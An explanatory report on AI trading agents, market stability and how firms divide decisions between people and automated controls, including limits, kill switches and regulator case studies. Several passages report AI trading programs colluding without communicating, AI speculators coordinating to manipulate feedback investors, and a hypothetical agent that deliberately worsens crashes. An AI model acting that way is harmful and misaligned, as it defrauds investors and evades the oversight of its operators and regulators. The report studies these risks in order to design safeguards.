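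In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, reported in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, reinforcement-learning programs learn to collude without communicating. These informed traders learn to trade less on their information than they would under competition. Hall (2024), in the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?*, reports that in some settings the programs' profits came close to those of a full cartel, while prices became less informative and liquidity fell.

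They can get there in two ways. When there is little random trading, the programs learn the strategy in the table, in which an unexpectedly large price move triggers a period of tough competition. The strategy requires each program to infer from the price what its rival did, so it stops working when random orders move the price a lot.

In noisier markets, a flaw in how the programs learn gradually makes them all too cautious in the same way. A program that trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck lowers its estimate of that action and may never try it again, so the estimate stays too low. If luck makes the estimate too high, the program repeats the action and corrects the estimate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls this bias "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even when prices are efficient. It may be the more relevant mechanism in volatile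 markets if panic selling makes prices harder to interpret.

In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong simulated competing market makers that used deep reinforcement learning to quote prices. The market makers' spreads settled above the competitive level. To an ordinary investor, this would look like a permanently higher trading cost, with no crash to draw attention to it.

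These simulated programs have an easier task than real ones because they meet the same rivals under the same rules for a very large number of rounds. In real markets, firms change their programs, competitors come and go, and market conditions shift. A new competitor in the table's market could profit by buying whenever the other two held back. The simulations don't show that any trading firm's programs collude now, but they do show that collusion doesn't need an agreement, which matters because laws against price-fixing usually require one.

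Dou and Goldstein's newer work is about programs that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

The basic strategy predates AI. A speculator buys a share and pushes its price from $100 to $102, feedback investors see the rise and push it to $106, and the speculator sells to them. The first purchase makes sense only as part of this plan, so a program that judged each trade by its immediate profit would have no basis for making it. Volatility-control funds are an obvious target when prices fall, because anyone can estimate when they will sell. They are a less reliable target when prices rise, because a sharp rise also increases their volatility forecasts and makes them sell. As with the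 earlier work, the finding concerns what such programs could do, and nobody has reported catching one doing it.

### The Bank of England's view

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, set out the main worries in a May 2024 speech that was explicitly about future risks and Hall's own views. One of the two neural-network traders Hall imagined, "Val", estimates fair values and trades on them. Because Val outperforms people, it attracts more capital, which makes prices more accurate but leaves fewer traders who think differently. As the easy profits shrink, Val's owners need more leverage to sustain their returns.

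Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, whose highly regarded models and large debts brought it close to collapse in 1998. Hall conceded that the new models might make the market more diverse at first, and expected them to make it less diverse only later. Ross and colleagues found correlated errors among models, which gives Hall's intuition some support, though they tested only seven models.

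"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It might learn to amplify shocks because unstable markets are profitable, and this behaviour could stay hidden until a shock occurred. Hall therefore wanted stress tests to look for such behaviour as well as check whether a firm would survive. An ordinary backtest can't reveal it, because past prices don't react to the program's trades.

At that time, Hall did not see these risks in the market. Hall cited a Dutch regulator's survey, which had found that proprietary traders were using mostly simple regression models. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the Commons news brief *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

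The Bank has since put more effort into testing. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank had rejected the committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach and pointed to simulations that cover herding. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, are studying AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and she doubts that people can realistically approve every action the agents take (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

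Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026. According to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

The *Financial Stability Report*, which followed on 26 November, points to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also thinks agents could cause harm even if each one works as its owner intended, as in the selling loop above.

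The same article cites an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms in general, so some of these agents may do work unrelated to trading, such as handling customer complaints.

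Hall's three warnings rest on different kinds of evidence. Researchers have observed that fast traders take more liquidity than they supply when many shares fall together, and simple trading rules are enough to produce this behaviour. Forced selling by leveraged funds has amplified real price falls, but the evidence that language models would also amplify falls comes from simulations and one unusual cryptocurrency contest. Trading programs have so far learned to collude only in simulations, and a program like Flo that deliberately worsens a crash is still a thought experiment.

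Project Logos may show which of these dangers are plausible, but as a simulation it can't show how large they are in practice. To measure their size, researchers would need records from a day of real market stress, like the ones Kirilenko and colleagues had, with every order linked to an account and labels on accounts run by AI agents.

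## Deciding what people should decide

A volatility-control fund that sells into a thin market is working as designed, and someone has to decide whether its rule should apply that day. In an *override*, a person changes or cancels what the system would have done. An override can stop a system that was right, so its value depends on how often the system is wrong, how well people can tell, and how fast they act.

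### Arguments for a hybrid, and their weak points

*Human-AI Synergy in Statistical Arbitrage* (2026), a review in the journal *Risks* of 52 studies, argues for a hybrid approach to statistical arbitrage, which usually means betting that a price gap between related assets will close. In the proposed system, machine learning finds the trades and people supervise it at four points. They set hard limits on positions and losses, check promising but risky signals, stop the system in a crisis, and regularly review whether its signals make economic sense. The system then retrains on a record of their interventions.

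The article proposes this framework but does not test it, and calls it "an analytical blueprint rather than an empirically validated trading system". Its closest evidence comes from banks, whose loan-loss models relied too heavily on past data during the pandemic. Manual adjustments reportedly reduced the damage, but a bank can adjust a loan model over weeks, while a trading desk may have minutes. Retraining could also backfire, because if managers halt the system out of fear, it will learn from those decisions. This makes the article's proviso that human corrections must rest on sound judgment especially important.

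People know things that are missing from the data. The manager of the imaginary fund may know that a client will withdraw $40 million next week, or that a price spike came from a faulty feed. This advantage is shrinking, because language models can now read news and company filings. The remaining advantage is mostly private knowledge, which a fund can often enter into the system instead of giving someone a veto.

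Some of what people call context is just opinion. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a language-model trading agent that has run since August 2026, mainly on a paper account (live prices, no real money). Every night it proposes changes to its own trading rules. Zhang, who was also the operator, refused two proposals to buy near the market price after a rally, believing that semiconductor shares move in cycles and would come back down. The agent's reasoning was coherent and broke no rule. The paper doesn't report returns, so readers can't tell whether the refusals saved money.

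People may also recognise a new regime before a model detects it. In early 2020, a person could work out that closing shops and offices would hurt profits, even though recent price data contained no pandemic. But managers also have few crises to learn from, and someone who has traded for twenty years has been through perhaps four. Managers who recognise a new regime must still decide how to trade, and one who understood the pandemic could still have sold at the market's low on 23 March 2020.

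Accountability also affects which decisions people should make. An article from CFA Institute describes a hypothetical system that trades for clients while no manager is awake and no committee is meeting. Clients and regulators want a person to answer for the losses, because a program can't lose its job or its licence. Yet a person who clicks "approve" 500 times a day answers for trades without really controlling them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Accountability means more for decisions that a person has time to understand, such as which markets the system may trade and how much it may lose.

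Speed is another reason for oversight. A faulty program that sends 100 orders of $10,000 every second trades $30 million in half a minute, and it may not detect its own fault, so the check has to come from outside the program. Separate code that blocks orders above a limit will react faster than a person.

People are more useful for catching faults that no rule covers. In AllPath, four strategies stayed in draft status for days with their stop-losses (instructions to sell after a set fall) inactive, while every screen showed them as normal. The code checks missed this, and the operator found it by hand.

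People can also cause such faults. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed four cryptocurrency agents that their own company runs. From 13 to 25 August 2026, during an infrastructure change, a configuration setting disabled the code that carried out the agents' stop-losses and profit targets. The researchers attribute the fault to people and infrastructure, not to any decision by an agent.

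### How people and models perform together

The best-known evidence for combining people and machines in finance is about forecasts. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, and it beat most stock analysts. The model did better when there was a lot of transparent information, while analysts did better when institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies that were in financial distress or whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents. Combining the two substantially reduced extreme errors, which is the benefit a fund would most want in a volatile market.

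The average gain was smaller. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that the combination beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts, where 50% would be an even match. It also beat the model alone in most years.

No analyst in the study could overrule the model. The combination was itself a model that took the analysts' forecasts as an extra input and weighted them by formula. The result is therefore evidence that people have useful information, but it doesn't show that they should make the final decision, although it is often taken as support for human oversight. The study also predates current language models, which may have narrowed the analysts' advantage in interpreting text.

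Results are worse when people have the last word. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own, probably because people could not tell when to defer to it. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and gains in creative ones. The experiments are out of date as a measure of AI's ability, but people may still struggle to know when to defer as models improve. If models now outperform people at more tasks, adding a person will tend to worsen the result in more cases.

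Incentives can distort people's judgment about when to override a model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's recommendations about which products a retailer should stock. Downward changes made up 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores but 37% for independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less, and the independent stores missed sales as a result. Discretion did help when the model had little historical data or the environment was uncertain, conditions that also arise in a market crisis. But a trading supervisor who is blamed for losses and gets no credit for gains has a similar incentive to cut positions too often.

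Public evidence on fund managers who override their own models is scarce, partly because funds rarely publish what the model would have done. The AllPath study is a recent but very small exception. For the first two and a half weeks, the agent needed the operator's approval for every change to its trading rules. It proposed six changes, and the operator approved four. The median decision took 8.8 hours, and the slowest took more than three days because of a weekend.

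For the next five weeks, the agent's changes took effect within about two minutes if they passed automatic checks for problems such as conflicting versions. All 56 passed. The agent added 19 new rules in this period, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after they had been active for a median of eight days. So the operator still reviewed the rules, but only after they had taken effect. Zhang notes that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong.

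In its nightly review, the agent also caught an important mistake in a file that a person had set up. A strategy for Nvidia shares set its position caps in percent (below 12) but measured positions as decimals (0.2 for 20%), so the caps could never have any effect. The operator approved the correction, and the only drawback of requiring approval was some delay.

*AllPath* covers one person over two periods with different market conditions and used no real money, so it can't show which arrangement is safer. It does show that the two checks catch different things. The code rejected nothing in either period because every proposal was well formed, while the operator rejected proposals over a disagreement about the market.

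In an online simulation for *TrustTrade* (2026), 19 people tended to reach their final decision early and keep to it as more information arrived, while nine language-model traders changed course more often. The people had small drawdowns but unremarkable risk-adjusted returns, and keeping to an early decision helps only if that decision is right.

Naja and colleagues found that, over 2,627 positions, 97.5% of the agents' gross losses stayed within the stops they had declared at the outset, and that the agents didn't take more risk after losing. However, separate code carried out the stops, most of the positions were simulated, and the agent that lost money followed its rules about as well as the profitable ones. These results support enforcing limits in code, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents' judgment needs supervision.

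### What overrides are worth

A simple calculation can replace some of the argument. Suppose a trading system faces 100 stress days. On 10 of them it is broken and loses $2 million a day, and on the other 90 it earns $0.2 million a day. A supervisor halts it on 70% of the broken days and, by mistake, on 30% of the good ones. If a halt comes early enough to prevent the whole day's profit or loss:

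gain from overrides = (broken days × share halted × loss avoided) − (good days × share halted × profit missed)

The supervisor avoids $14 million of losses (10 × 0.7 × $2 million) and misses $5.4 million of profits (90 × 0.3 × $0.2 million), for a net gain of $8.6 million. Without the supervisor, the system would have lost $2 million over the 100 days.

If the system is broken on only 2 of the 100 days, a supervisor with the same skill avoids $2.8 million of losses but misses about $5.9 million of profits, for a net loss of about $3.1 million. The supervisor breaks even at just over 4 broken days.

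The first case is also less impressive than it looks, because a system that is broken on 10 days loses money overall, and even halting it on a coin flip would gain $1 million. With 2 broken days, a supervisor has to be about five times as likely to halt on a broken day as on a good one to break even (98 × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 2) = 4.9), but this supervisor is only 2.3 times as likely.

The fund can't know in advance which case it is in. If a system failed on 1 of its first 20 stress days, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. That range includes both examples, and narrowing it much would take decades of crises.

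Delay also reduces what overrides save. If losses come in the first few minutes of a broken day while profits build up slowly on good days, a supervisor might act only after $1.5 million of each $2 million has been lost. With 10 broken days, the overrides then save $3.5 million but still cost $5.4 million, turning the gain of $8.6 million into a loss of $1.9 million.

The calculation leaves out an important argument for the supervisor, that a large loss may harm a fund beyond the money lost. A leveraged fund that would have to close after losing $4 million might reasonably accept a supervisor who costs $3.1 million on average. But this is an argument for limiting the loss, which a hard limit in code may do at a lower cost.

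To estimate these rates, a fund can keep running the halted system on paper and record what it would have earned. Real failures are too rare to provide much data, so the fund also needs drills. Some airport scanners insert fake images of weapons to test whether staff are paying attention. A fund could place faulty orders in a supervisor's queue and block them from reaching the market. After 50 drills, a detection rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

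### Complacency, distrust and panic

A supervisor's 70% and 30% will change over time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users missed far more problems than people who had only the instruments. A trading supervisor who has watched a system work for 500 days in a row is in a similar position, and probably a worse one, because markets have no instrument that gives a correct reading to check the system against.

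Misleading screens make the bias worse. AllPath once displayed the time an order was submitted as if it were the time of the trade, and the operator misunderstood the account's position for 17 hours. The operator also approved 53 of the 57 changes that came up in conversations with the agent, but this high approval rate does not prove complacency, because the operator may have prompted many of the changes.

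In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose whether to rely on it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. People often forgave the same mistakes in a human forecaster. Supervisors may therefore be most likely to halt a trading system just after a bad day, whether or not anything is broken.

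In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. This suggests that letting supervisors make limited adjustments could be a practical compromise. If the supervisor in the example can cut the position by only a quarter, the gain with 10 broken days falls to about $2.2 million, but the loss with 2 broken days falls to about $0.8 million.

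Panic is a separate problem because it arises from the market, not the system. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2022) studied more than 600,000 US brokerage accounts. They defined a panic sale as an account losing at least 90% of its shareholdings within a month, mostly through selling. Such sales were rare but clustered during sharp market falls, and nearly a third of the people who made them did not return to risky investments during the study.

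In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) found that even financial professionals took less risk in an experiment after reading about a market crash than after reading about a boom. Both groups faced the same bet, so the reading gave them no good reason to take less risk, whereas a real crash might.

Wang's language-model agents also sold near the low of March 2020 and were slow to buy back, so replacing a frightened manager with an agent does not necessarily prevent panic selling.

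The table applies the earlier calculation to different states of mind. The halting rates are invented for illustration, and the gains are in millions of dollars over 100 stress days.

| Supervisor | Halts on broken days | Halts on good days | Gain, 10 broken | Gain, 5 broken | Gain, 2 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70% | 30% | +8.6 | +1.3 | −3.1 |
| Complacent | 20% | 1% | +3.8 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
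| Shaken by a recent loss | 90% | 70% | +5.4 | −4.3 | −10.1 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | +1.0 | −4.5 | −7.8 |

When broken days are rare, false alarms are so expensive that the complacent supervisor does surprisingly well, and the shaken one does the most damage despite catching nearly every broken day. A fund therefore has as much reason to restrain a shaken supervisor as to alert a complacent one. It can do this by agreeing in calm markets which events justify a halt, such as faulty data or a closed exchange, and what position to hold afterwards. A loss on its own should justify a halt only if it exceeds what the system's tests led the fund to expect.

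### Can people approve everything?

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that having a person approve everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". AI systems can now carry out long sequences of actions by themselves, which existing financial rules were not designed for. For trading, Breeden wants authorities to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. Possible safeguards include agents whose objectives take account of public policy, and market-wide limits that would slow or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash.

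Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) presented this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. The speech itself is more tentative, suggesting only that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

Breeden gives no figures, but the point about numbers can be checked against the cryptocurrency fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, in which 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour. One person spending 30 seconds on each purchase, about the least a real check would take, would have needed almost 13 hours to approve them all.

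This means people can't approve every action, but they can still approve every decision. If the imaginary fund splits its $60 million sale into 200 orders, a manager can approve the sale once without reviewing each order. The dispute is over how broadly people can group actions before approval becomes meaningless. A manager who approves "sell $60 million in the next half hour" knows roughly what will happen, but one who approves "trade as you see fit this quarter" has granted a mandate and needs other controls.

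Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production by November. However, Breeden notes that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

St. Clair (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that working traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Both reasons are plausible. In markets where traders negotiate large deals directly, a dealer may offer a price in a crisis to a client it has known for years and refuse a stranger. But traders have an interest in believing this, and relationships matter less for S&P 500 futures, which trade on an electronic exchange.

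Some of their managers see it differently. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, heads of markets say AI is suited to hedging, bond markets and managing risk positions. One asks whether a firm might replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise. If each agent raised one question an hour and each question took ten minutes, the risk manager would need 80 minutes in every hour. So the team could work only if the agents rarely needed a decision or the firm accepted that nobody would look at most of what they did.

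Cryptocurrency businesses expect the change sooner. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. These forecasts are about who will place trades. Even if Svanevik is right, people will still have to decide how much money the agents get and what they may do with it.

### Dividing the decisions

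In most cases, whether a person should make a decision depends on how long it can wait and how much it would cost to undo. If there is time and a mistake would be expensive, a person should approve the decision first. If there is no time, the system has to follow a rule, which a person can change later. Human supervision suits cases in between, where a process lasts long enough for someone to notice a problem and stop the rest of it.

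| Decision | Time available | Arrangement | What the person needs to know | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate (markets, instruments, amount of capital) | Weeks | Approval | The largest bearable loss, and how the system behaved in replays of past crises | Refuse, narrow or withdraw the mandate |
| Model change | Days | Approval | The exact change, the log of trials, and the effect on current positions | Reject the change or restore the old version |
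| Setting risk limits | Days | Approval | Potential losses at crisis levels of volatility and trading cost | Tighten a limit alone, loosen it only with a second person |
| Enforcing risk limits | Seconds or less | Automatic rule | What the rule blocked, and why | Investigate, but not waive the limit on the spot |
| Restart after a halt | Usually hours | Approval | The cause, the true positions and any orders still open | Restart at reduced size, or refuse |
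| Ordinary orders | Seconds | Automatic rule, with supervision | Total exposure, trading costs and unusual patterns | Cancel the remaining orders |
| Large or unusual orders | Minutes | Approval with a deadline | The reason, the expected cost and the risk of waiting | Accept, shrink, delay or cancel |

People's knowledge of context is most valuable when they set the mandate. Price histories don't show when a pension fund has to pay its members or how much a client can lose before withdrawing. The owners also have time to think about the mandate, and they can be accountable for it in a way that nobody can be for the 400th order of the day. They should set it before the system trades, because panic distorts decisions like rewriting the mandate in the middle of a crash.

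Restoring an old version of a model does not undo the trades that the new one made. Model changes also accumulate. When AllPath's agent could change its own rules, it moved four of its selling thresholds closer to the market price and five further away, so it was loosening some limits on losses while tightening others. A fund could let changes that only reduce risk take effect at once and hold the rest for approval. AllPath's code never lets the agent change its own level of authority, a restriction worth copying under any arrangement.

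When a system searches for new strategies, a person can't review every candidate. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) recommends that researchers instead decide in advance which market mechanisms are plausible, which exposures are unacceptable and how much evidence a signal needs before it goes into production. The program then searches within those boundaries. This approach fits the evidence on overfitting, because a person who reviews only the winning backtest sees a result that is mostly luck.

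Setting risk limits takes judgment, so people should do it, but they can do it badly. They may fix leverage without regard to volatility, as in the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied. A limit on expected loss, unlike one on leverage, adapts when volatility changes. If the imaginary fund caps the loss from a three-standard-deviation day at $6 million, it can hold $200 million of futures when daily volatility is 1%, but only $67 million when it is 3%. Once a limit is set, enforcement should be automatic, because traders usually most want an exception in the conditions the limit was meant for. The next section describes these controls in detail.

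Restarting a halted system is the clearest case for requiring human approval. The system has stopped sending orders, so there is usually time to investigate, and restarting it with the fault still present would repeat the loss. The person who approves the restart needs to know what caused the halt and should compare the system's record of its positions with the broker's, since AllPath once recorded trades that had never taken place. It also helps if that person did not build the system and does not earn a bonus from its profits.

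A halted fund is still exposed to the market through the positions it holds. With $100 million of futures and daily volatility of 3%, it gains or loses about $3 million on a typical day. Someone must therefore have the authority to reduce the position by hand during the halt, within limits agreed beforehand.

For single orders, the right form of oversight depends on size. Suppose the imaginary fund's system proposes its $60 million sale when daily volatility is 3%. The value of those futures will typically move by about $0.2 million if a manager takes five minutes to approve the sale, and by about $0.7 million if approval takes an hour. These moves can go either way, so waiting mainly adds risk rather than raising the average cost. Selling by mistake and buying back would cost about $65,000 at April 2025 rates, plus or minus any market move in between.

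A five-minute delay is therefore tolerable if the manager can spot a faulty order, but an hour's delay is hard to justify. One workable design is to let the sale go ahead after a deadline unless the manager has objected, so that the fund isn't left with too large a position if the manager is asleep. A purchase that would increase risk should be cancelled unless the manager approves it by the deadline.

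## Setting limits and stop controls

After a manager approves the imaginary fund's $60 million sale, several automatic controls still apply to the order. Software checks its price and size before it leaves the firm, alarms go off if the trades look wrong, a kill switch can cancel the rest of the order, and the exchange can pause the whole market. Regulators have published detailed accounts of how these kinds of controls failed at Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma. In all three cases, staff received warnings or knew of a weakness before the worst of the damage.

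### Limits before an order leaves

The imaginary fund, with $200 million of capital, might set these limits:

| Limit | Setting | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Price | No sale more than 1% below the latest price | Selling at any price into an empty order book |
| Single order | $5 million | An extra zero |
| All orders in an hour | $100 million | A huge trade in pieces that each look normal |
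| Position | $250 million, counting open orders as if they had filled | Buying the same thing again and again |
| Leverage | 1.25 | Keeping the same position after losing capital |
| Loss in one day | $4 million, after which the system may only sell | A strategy that obeys every other limit and still loses |

The $60 million sale passes if the system splits it into 200 orders of $300,000. The position and leverage limits allow the same amount of futures at first, but if the fund's capital falls to $160 million, the leverage limit allows only $200 million.

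Counting open orders toward the position limit matters in fast markets. Suppose the fund holds $200 million of futures and has another $80 million of purchases waiting to fill. A limit that counts only completed trades could still allow a new $50 million purchase, and the position would reach $330 million if every order fills.

These checks should run in separate code that the trading system can't change, because stating the risk did not restrain the cryptocurrency agents described earlier.

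### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units, each worth about $7,700, instead of the field for dollars.

A data fault hid the mistake. The software could not get the index price, so it used a default value of −1, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000. That was the number the trader expected to see for a $58 million sale.

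A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The rest were *hard blocks*, which nobody on the desk can override. A final box showed the remaining total of $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Point in the process | Value of orders remaining |
|---|---|
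| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks on individual shares | $196 billion |
| After checks on entry to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Orders that no control suspended during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 the limit there was $4 billion. London's $2 billion limit applied to each share separately, and the average order in the basket was below it, at about $1.3 billion.

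The algorithm's slow pace also helped. It was spreading the sale over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. Even so, an index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup raised that threshold from 5% to 15% because markets were so volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 error, so it was still too loose when the error happened. FINRA supervises US brokers, and its *Market Access* guidance recommends making sure that temporary thresholds return to their earlier values.

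A firm could instead set the threshold at five times daily volatility, which would be 5% when daily volatility is 1% and 15% when it is 3%. The threshold would tighten automatically when volatility fell. But a faulty order that moves prices also raises measured volatility, which would loosen the threshold, so the calculation should use volatility from before the order arrived.

### Alarms during trading

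The Citigroup team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, so another desk was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. While Citigroup was selling, the desk phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market had dropped.

A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

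Human review missed the error when the order was approved. The trader caught it eleven minutes later, at 09:07, on a separate screen that measured the desk's risk. The screen should have shown a position of about +$1.1 billion, but it showed −$800 million and was changing fast. The trader now had an independent number to compare with the expected one. A firm can build this comparison into its approvals by having a second system calculate the order's value from different data.

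Alarms also need to be ranked by priority. The PRA notes that in 2018 Citigroup's monitoring screen did not rank alerts by value, so staff handled them one after another. They could therefore deal with a $10,000 problem before a $10 billion one. If nobody answers an alarm within, say, 30 seconds, the system should suspend the order automatically, at least when the order is large.

### The kill switch and Knight Capital

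A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops its system from sending new ones. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, badly needed one on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one, which still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting that switched this program on. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the completed shares and never retested the program.

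When the market opened, the server kept sending orders that it had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in short sales, and lost more than $460 million. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though it also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions.

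Knight lacked several controls. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault almost at once. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in less than a second.

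People had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too. Using a kill switch after five minutes might have limited the loss to about $50 million, even if nobody yet understood the cause.

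For a stop switch to work, someone on duty must be allowed to use it without asking permission. It must also work when the trading system fails, for example by cutting the connection at the broker. The firm should test the switch regularly, because one that nobody has used for years may no longer work properly, as happened with Knight's old program.

### Exchange circuit breakers

Unlike a kill switch, which stops one firm's trading, a market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone's. In the US, share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Circuit breakers paused trading four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% level. Individual shares have their own, narrower limits.

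A pause gives people time to check whether news or a fault caused the fall, and it lets buyers return. In the flash crash of 2010, prices began to recover after a five-second pause. But market-wide circuit breakers are too coarse to protect a single firm. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% without setting off a market-wide pause, and the S&P 500's 4.4% fall on 5 November 2026 didn't reach the first threshold.

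Circuit breakers can also speed up a fall. If traders expect trading to stop at −7%, those who must sell have a reason to hurry at −6%. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause at 5% and a stop for the rest of the day at 7%. On 7 January the market hit the 7% threshold within a couple of minutes of reopening after the pause, and the authorities suspended the scheme that evening. The two thresholds were probably too close together.

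### When stopping does harm

Suppose a fund buys $50 million of shares and plans to hedge them by selling $50 million of futures. If the kill switch stops the system between the two trades, the fund is left with $50 million of unhedged shares. With daily volatility of 3%, a position that was meant to carry little risk would typically gain or lose $1.5 million a day.

The PRA describes a small accident of this kind at Citigroup in May 2018. A desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price for a client. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase in time but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The size limit worked as intended, but the monitoring system did not link the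 two orders.

Stops can also reduce the liquidity available to other traders. If five market makers each supply a fifth of the depth and two stop at the same volatility threshold, depth falls by 40%. If price impact is inversely proportional to depth, each sale then moves the price 67% further. The extra volatility could push the other three market makers over their thresholds.

A system needs more than one kind of stop. *Reduce-only* mode, which allows only trades that shrink positions, suits a large loss or a volatile market. A full halt suits times when the system's record of its positions may be wrong, because any trade could then add to the problem. Automatically selling everything is the most dangerous option, since it sends the largest order at the worst time and may rely on faulty records.

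### Two Sigma and changes to models

An employee of Two Sigma, a large US quantitative fund manager, made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen investment models, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, a copy of the SEC's January 2025 announcement. Order limits would not have caught this, because the individual orders could all have been of normal size and price while the models behind them were wrong.

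Two Sigma had no control that blocked changes to its models until a second person approved them. Employees had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. It repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

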